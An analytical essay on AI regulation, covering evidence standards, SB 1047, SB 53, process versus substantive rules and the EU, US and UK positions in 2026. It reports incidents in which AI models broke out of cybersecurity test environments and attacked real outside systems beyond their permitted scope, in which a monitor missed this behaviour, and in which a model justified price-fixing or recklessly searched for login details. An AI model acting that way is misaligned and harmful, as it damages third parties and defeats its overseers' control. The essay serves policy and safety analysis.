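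Levy and Perl cite a comparison of the method's estimates with exact calculations on 300-neuron networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The estimates were within 1% of the exact results and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This is encouraging for small networks and ordinary failure rates, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate for failure rates as low as one in a billion.

The developer also has to allow for chance in the choice of images. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which for n images and 99% confidence gives a margin of

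√(ln 100 / 2n)

A margin of one in 1,000 requires about 2.3 million images, and a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million images a second. Failures per image would still have to be converted into failures per hour. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Their braking case is a proof of concept with no measured failure rate, so it shows how an authority could organise a certificate but not that a real car could qualify for one at the aviation standard.

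Even a valid certificate would lapse when conditions changed. If the car in the table went on sale in a country where drivers met glare 30% of the time, its total would rise from 0.9 to 1.7 failures per billion hours. It would no longer meet the limit, although its network had not changed. The certificate would not cover fog, because nobody included it in the range of disturbances. A significant software update would require a new test.

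Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that makes the car perform a safe manoeuvre when conditions go beyond the certified range. But the monitor would have to recognise those conditions, including ones its designers had not expected. The certificate also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, and random sampling can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the network fails badly.

The method is harder to use with language models. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the results often failed the check for a bell curve. Some estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the exact value, but without the bell curve the method gives no formal guarantee.

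The proposal's best feature is that it forces an authority to decide publicly how much risk it will accept. The authority can then set a measured limit on a concrete risk such as glare, but not on a danger that nobody thought to test for.

### What people had foreseen before the 2026 break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) first disclosed the break-ins by Claude models, which happened after a configuration error left security tests connected to the internet.

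Anthropic already knew about milder forms of the behaviour, in which its models reasoned their way past a limit or took harmful steps to complete a task. Its earlier system cards had described one model that justified price-fixing in a business simulation and another that recklessly searched for login details.

The company had not foreseen how serious the consequences could be. Its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise in which some signs suggested a simulation, others suggested the real internet, and the task had no intended solution within the permitted area.

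The open connection was a separate fault outside the model, so a simple check of the network could have found it, but studying the model's activations could not. Anthropic said in August that it had largely relied on the test environment's configuration as a single layer of defence. Its monitoring had covered evaluations poorly, especially those run in other organisations' environments.

The danger came from the model's tendency combined with the open connection. An examiner who knew about the tendency could have warned that a model might cause harm if it reached real systems, even without knowing how it would get there. That warning would have justified checking every connection before a test.

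The separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows that this kind of incident can happen without a configuration error. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

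That is about one run in five. If the true rate was the same and the runs were independent, 20 runs had less than a 1% chance of all being clean. Testers could therefore discover this problem without millions of trials, as long as they tested the model under the right conditions.

Anthropic also had a small warning during training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake.

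The investigation itself showed that an examination can easily mislead. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures and that the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their beliefs.

The monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. Two checks can fail together when both rely on the model's own account, so a set of methods needs to include some that don't rely on that account.

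Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. It also asks outside testers to confirm that each sandbox is closed and that each task can be solved. It asks them to tell models not to use the internet, rather than tell them they have no access. These measures address a risk that is now concrete. Anthropic expects its tests to still have other gaps, and rules for unknown risks have to deal with such gaps.

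## How much evidence a rule needs: the dispute from 2024 to 2026

Buiten wanted lawmakers to identify concrete risks before choosing a rule, but she did not say how much evidence they would need. In 2024, California's legislature faced that question when it passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent disasters that no AI system had yet caused.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models and companies supplying the computing power to train them to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the developers. "Frontier" models are the most capable at a given time.

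Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by the cost and computing power of their training, regardless of the risk they posed. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because a small, specialised model that the law did not cover might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model even when the model did something harmless.

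Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but wanted any law to draw on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. Such an analysis measures what successive models can do and projects the trend forward. This is weaker evidence than a record of actual harm, so his standard could be met before anyone was harmed. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he enlisted the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts to work on such an analysis.

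Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, rejected any suggestion that it lacked empirical evidence. He pointed out in a California State Senate press release that AI companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. The companies' statements are a reason to take the danger seriously, but they are expert opinion about the future rather than measured evidence.

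### The demand for proof of marginal risk

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers, including Bommasani and Arora, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". They did not define the latter phrase, which would presumably cover a ban or a licence requirement but not a duty to fill in a form.

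They recommended studying marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what existing technologies already make possible. If five of 100 beginners would succeed at a dangerous laboratory procedure with only a search engine, and eight would succeed with a search engine and a chatbot, the chatbot adds three successes.

Bommasani and colleagues still wanted governments to act in the meantime. They favoured transparency requirements for advanced models and suggested that a public registry might help. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after release, and tests that would give early warning of dangerous abilities.

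Their most original suggestion was a blueprint that matches possible findings to policy responses in advance. Two people who put the chance of a large AI-enabled cyberattack at 1% and 50% could still agree today on what the government should do if a model proves able to break into a well-defended network by itself.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took a harder line that December in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He argued that the United States should depart from its existing rules only once it understands the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems. Many people had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security. People had also feared that deepfakes would skew the 2024 US presidential election, but Casado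 saw no meaningful example of that.

Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues do, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI tripled the number of successful phishing attacks, Bommasani and colleagues would count the increase as marginal risk, but Casado might not, because phishing isn't a new class of risk. He credits leading academics with the idea of marginal risk but leaves out the transparency requirements that Bommasani and colleagues recommended alongside it.

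Casado's best point is that laws written for computers in general already apply to AI systems. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a chatbot, and discrimination law already covers a bank's lending model. Casado's examples are less convincing, because GPT-2's harmlessness is weak evidence that models with abilities it never had are also harmless.

### Why the available evidence may be biased

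Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing. They accept that good policy needs evidence, but argue that companies and researchers decide which evidence exists, so a government that relies on whatever is available will overlook some risks.

One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and management decisions behind it, so other developers could not learn from them.

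Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, and testers can check the result. But the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect.

A new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those nine flights were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe, because the 95% upper limit on its failure rate was still about 28%, assuming the flights were independent.

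Casper and colleagues also argue that industry has too much influence on AI research. They cite a study which found that most of the computer science professors it examined had at some point worked for or taken money from large technology companies.

Casper and colleagues compare the debate with earlier ones over tobacco and global warming. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The researchers print both statements next to a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047 and ask readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

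The tobacco comparison shows that people can abuse a request for evidence, but not that the critics of SB 1047 did. By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. In 2024, nobody had comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues also accuse Bommasani and colleagues of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI laws might affect, including a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI firms. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, whose help Newsom sought after the veto. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note doesn't name the affiliations. The authors should have disclosed these ties, but the ties don't refute their argument, and some of the article's recommendations would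 give the same companies more paperwork.

### Rules that produce evidence

The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what a system may be or do, like a ban on a food ingredient. A process rule requires tests, records, disclosure or reports, like a nutrition label. Casper and colleagues argue that scientific uncertainty can justify delaying a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because it reduces the uncertainty.

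Suppose there is a 10% chance that a type of AI system causes $1 billion of damage a year. A ban would prevent the damage but cost $300 million a year in lost benefits. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the ban seems to cost more than it saves.

Now suppose that a reporting rule costs $5 million a year and would reveal any damage. If the system turned out to be harmful, lawmakers could ban it and save $1 billion minus $300 million each year. The expected saving is

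0.1 × (1,000 − 300) = $70 million a year

which easily covers the cost of the reports. But if the reports had only a 5% chance of revealing the damage, the expected saving would fall to $3.5 million, less than they cost. The case for a process rule therefore depends on how informative the reports are. It does not require proof of the harm.

Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. The rules could require developers to register advanced models, assess their risks, let outsiders assess those risks, describe their security and report incidents. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025. The United States and the UK had each adopted one, by setting up a government institute to study AI.

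Without such duties, companies have a reason not to write down what they know. A legal guide that Casper and colleagues quote warns that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later help an opposing lawyer win a case. A company can't protect itself this way if the law requires it to keep records. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors.

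They expect two objections. The first is that 15 duties are too many, and they reply that the leading developers had already promised to do the most burdensome of them. The second is that reports will lead to stricter laws. They reply that this will happen only if lawmakers find the reports persuasive, which is how they think evidence-based policy should work.

They also defend thresholds based on computing power, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom disliked. If a registration rule covers a harmless model by mistake, a company does some unnecessary paperwork. That answers half of his complaint, but a dangerous model below the threshold still goes unregistered, and officials may not know they have missed it.

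Amodei makes a better objection in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, based on Anthropic's experience writing its own safety framework. With a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the effort can easily go to things that turn out to matter little, while the biggest risks are missing from the list. A legislature also takes much longer to amend a law than a company takes to amend its own framework.

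This applies to process rules as well. Casper and colleagues call their goals "risk-agnostic" because the goals don't assume any particular danger. That is true of a registry, but anyone who assesses a model has to decide which risks to look for. A legal duty to test for the wrong ones costs money and reassures people without good reason.

Bommasani and colleagues and their critics all want transparency, early warning and incident reports. They differ mainly on timing. Bommasani and colleagues want research on which models a transparency law should cover and how much developers should disclose. Casper and colleagues would start requiring disclosure now and correct the details later.

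### The Collingridge dilemma

The British academic David Collingridge described the problem behind this dispute in 1980. A technology is easiest to control when it is new, but at that stage nobody knows what effects it will have. By the time the effects are clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. A bank choosing its first lending model can easily pick a readable one. Ten years later, it may have dismissed the staff who used to assess applications and built its other systems around an opaque model.

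Process rules ease the dilemma by providing information earlier, while change is still easy. They don't remove it, because businesses keep adopting the technology while officials read the reports.

A more pessimistic view is that regulation is bound to fail as long as nobody can interpret the models, because regulators who can't tell why a model behaves as it does can't know what to require of its developer. In April 2025, Amodei accepted a narrow version of this argument. He said techniques for examining a model's internals were too immature for a law to sensibly require companies to use them, because it was unclear what companies would have to do.

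The black box problem is a sound objection to rules that depend on interpreting a model, but not to regulation in general. A law that required proof that a model contains no deception would fail today, because no developer could provide the proof. But a law that limits an AI agent's access to payment systems, or requires a company to keep its transcripts, works even if no one can interpret the model.

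Incident reports can even help researchers understand the model by showing them where to look. Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from points in an old transcript and change the evidence only because it had a record of the break-in.

Collecting reports from several companies makes rare failures easier to recognize. Suppose five companies run similar models, each handling 50 million conversations a month, and a certain failure occurs once in 100 million conversations. In a given month, a single company has only a 9% chance of seeing the failure more than once, so it may dismiss a single case as a fluke. An agency that receives reports from all five has a 71% chance of seeing it more than once.

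Incident data can expose a risk that nobody had thought to test for, but only after something has gone wrong and somebody has recognised it. It works well for learning about failures that are frequent and mild at first, but poorly for a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller failures.

### Amodei's three positions

Dario Amodei's public statements show his view changing with the evidence. In April 2025, he opposed mandatory inspection of models' internals. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, so that they could learn from one another and outsiders could see which companies behaved responsibly. Anthropic later supported California's transparency law, SB 53, and a similar New York law, the RAISE Act.

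In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that much stronger action might eventually be necessary. It would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today", and on knowing enough about the danger to write rules that address it. Until then, he wanted limited rules that would show whether such evidence existed. He also argued that if tests required by law proved useless, the backlash would discredit later safety laws.

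The legal scholar Kevin Frazier broadly approved, and in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026) he complained that state legislators were acting on little evidence. Bills in Utah and Washington, for example, would make companion chatbots remind users as often as every hour that they were using AI, although nobody knew whether this helped. Frazier recommended collecting data on whether a law works and adding sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. He would reserve government intervention for "proven, empirical risks at the frontier". This is stricter than Amodei's test, because a danger can be imminent and well supported by evidence before anyone has proved it.

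By June 2026, Amodei thought that "the risks are clearly here" and that transparency was no longer enough. He now wanted the US government to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would have to examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

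The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April, as evidence. He wrote that it had proved the risk to cybersecurity, that biological risks "may soon follow", and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. By the standard he had set in January, this evidence supports binding rules on cyberattacks much better than rules on the other three dangers. Requiring tests in those areas is still easy to defend, because a testing requirement is a process rule that produces evidence. The power to block a release is a substantive rule, and Amodei would limit it to cases where an outside assessment has found an unacceptable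 risk.

### What made the Mythos danger concrete

Researchers found the danger by giving the model software to attack in a controlled setting and counting how often it succeeded, not by studying the model's features or circuits.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave the model a program's source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a security flaw. The model found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training could ask the model for an exploit in the evening and have a complete, working one the next morning.

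Security specialists checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its rating of the flaw's severity in 89% of them.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

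| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks in Anthropic's test on known browser flaws | 2 | 181 |
| Average steps completed in the 32-step simulation | 16 | 22 |
| Simulations finished, out of 10 attempts | 0 | 3 |

The first measure shows a sudden leap and the second a more modest improvement, so the trajectory analysis Newsom wanted would have depended heavily on what the analysts chose to measure. A forecast based on Opus 4.6's near-total failure to produce working attacks could easily have missed the improvement that came a few months later.

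Three successes in ten attempts is also a rough figure, compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A month later, the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

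These results describe a concrete risk. The harm is a break-in, the victims are organisations with weak defences, and the condition is that someone directs the model to attack and gives it access to the network. The source of the ability is known less exactly. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to attack software, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Nobody had traced it to particular parts of the neural network, but Anthropic could still act on the risk. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name the model's ability to build complete attacks as one of the main reasons Anthropic did not release it to everyone. The company gave it to selected technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could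 fix flaws before attackers found them (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The tests showed what the model could do, but not how often criminals would use such a model or whether it could defeat good defences. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Actual incidents became public only after Amodei's June essay. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic also began to disclose the break-ins during its own cybersecurity tests. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks and tightened its controls. These incidents showed, as the April tests had not, that models could attack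 real outsiders even when nobody had told them to.

Mythos Preview also came close to meeting the standard Casado had set less than 16 months earlier. Some of the flaws it found had survived decades of human review, and automated tools had run one faulty line of code five million times without catching the fault. This is good evidence that the model added to what existing tools could do. The case also shows that governments may depend on a developer's willingness to run such tests and publish the results.

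### Self-interest and other objections

Many critics doubted Anthropic's motives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused the company of manipulating the media. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he calls the pattern "scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI employees including Amodei warned about GPT-2. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions a long-standing charge that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

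The comparison with GPT-2 is a fair reason not to trust a company's fears, but the evidence in the two cases differs. The warnings about GPT-2 were mostly about what people might do with it. With Mythos Preview, maintainers of widely used software confirmed and fixed some of the flaws it had found, and a government institute ran its own tests.

The doom-marketing theory also does not fit well with the fact that Anthropic temporarily lost its foreign customers for its newest models after issuing its warnings. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that Washington barred foreign nationals from using those models that June, and that critics blamed the company's own warnings. About five in every 1,000 words Anthropic published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, eight times OpenAI's rate.

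Another charge is regulatory capture, in which a company promotes strict rules because its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of this. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic. Amodei answers that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies or apply only to the most advanced models. Frazier points out that startups dispute how much such exemptions help them.

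The capture argument gives lawmakers a good reason to let someone other than Anthropic write the tests and set the thresholds, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe. Casado's firm also has money at stake, since it invests in technology companies.

Sacks also predicts that an AI agency would work like a DMV, the US state office that issues driving licences and is known for long queues, and that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers went ahead. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison is limited because AI testers have no standard for loss of control as settled as the fridge temperatures a restaurant inspector checks. An AI agency would therefore be more likely to cause delays and refuse models arbitrarily, particularly over the dangers with the least evidence.

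*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, warns that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and agencies while drawing money and attention away from fixing weak computer systems. Making the risk concrete helps in choosing a remedy. If the victims are organisations with poor security, repairing their systems reduces the harm whichever model an attacker uses.

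### How SB 53 treats foreseen and unforeseen risks

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law followed a report by experts he had convened after the veto. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill much narrower than SB 1047.

Almost everything in SB 53 is a process rule. Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law doesn't set the standard those assessments have to meet, so a company could comply by publishing a lax standard and following it.

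*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form, which is a version of the marginal risk test.

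The definition therefore excludes dangers that nobody could foresee, but SB 53 deals with them indirectly. Large developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. From January 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, and its technology department must recommend changes to how the law defines the models and developers it covers.

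Before passing the bill, legislators substantially narrowed incident reporting, the part best suited to unknown risks. They limited several categories to incidents that cause harm. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring can count without injury, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 2026 break-ins were the kind of warning an incident system should collect, but they would probably not have required a report under these definitions, because they injured nobody, did far less than $1 billion in damage and showed no sign of concealment.

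The legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The computing power threshold has the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047, because a developer with efficient training methods can build a dangerous model without reaching it.

### The European, American and British positions in December 2026

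The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains more substantive rules. It bans some uses and lists others, including credit scoring and hiring, as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow human oversight. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't give a complete list of these risks.

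The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for some systems. The bank's lending model falls under the first date and a skin cancer program, as part of a medical device, under the second. Researchers had documented the faults of such systems in detail for a decade, and the evidence about them is much better than the evidence about loss of control. But identifying a concrete risk doesn't give a regulator a workable test for it, and the duties were delayed partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

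The same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people, and the ban took effect within five months. The harm, the victims and the source were all obvious, and a ban didn't require a technical standard for measuring an acceptable level of harm.

The United States has no comparable federal law, and President Trump has sent mixed signals. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Yet the government's June ban on foreign use of Anthropic's models was among the most drastic substantive rules any country had applied to a language model. Washington Examiner's *Security expert* reports that the White House then dropped the ban. A government without a settled process for testing models or weighing the evidence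 can still act, but companies and foreign customers can hardly predict when it will.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out Andy Burnham's plan to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law.

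Disclosure and independent checks are process rules, and governments that disagree about the danger may accept them more easily than limits on what a model can do. Human control is a substantive aim, and much harder to define for agents that work for hours without supervision. How well the compact deals with unknown risks will depend heavily on whether it counts near misses as incidents and whether the United States, which has the leading developers, agrees to report them.
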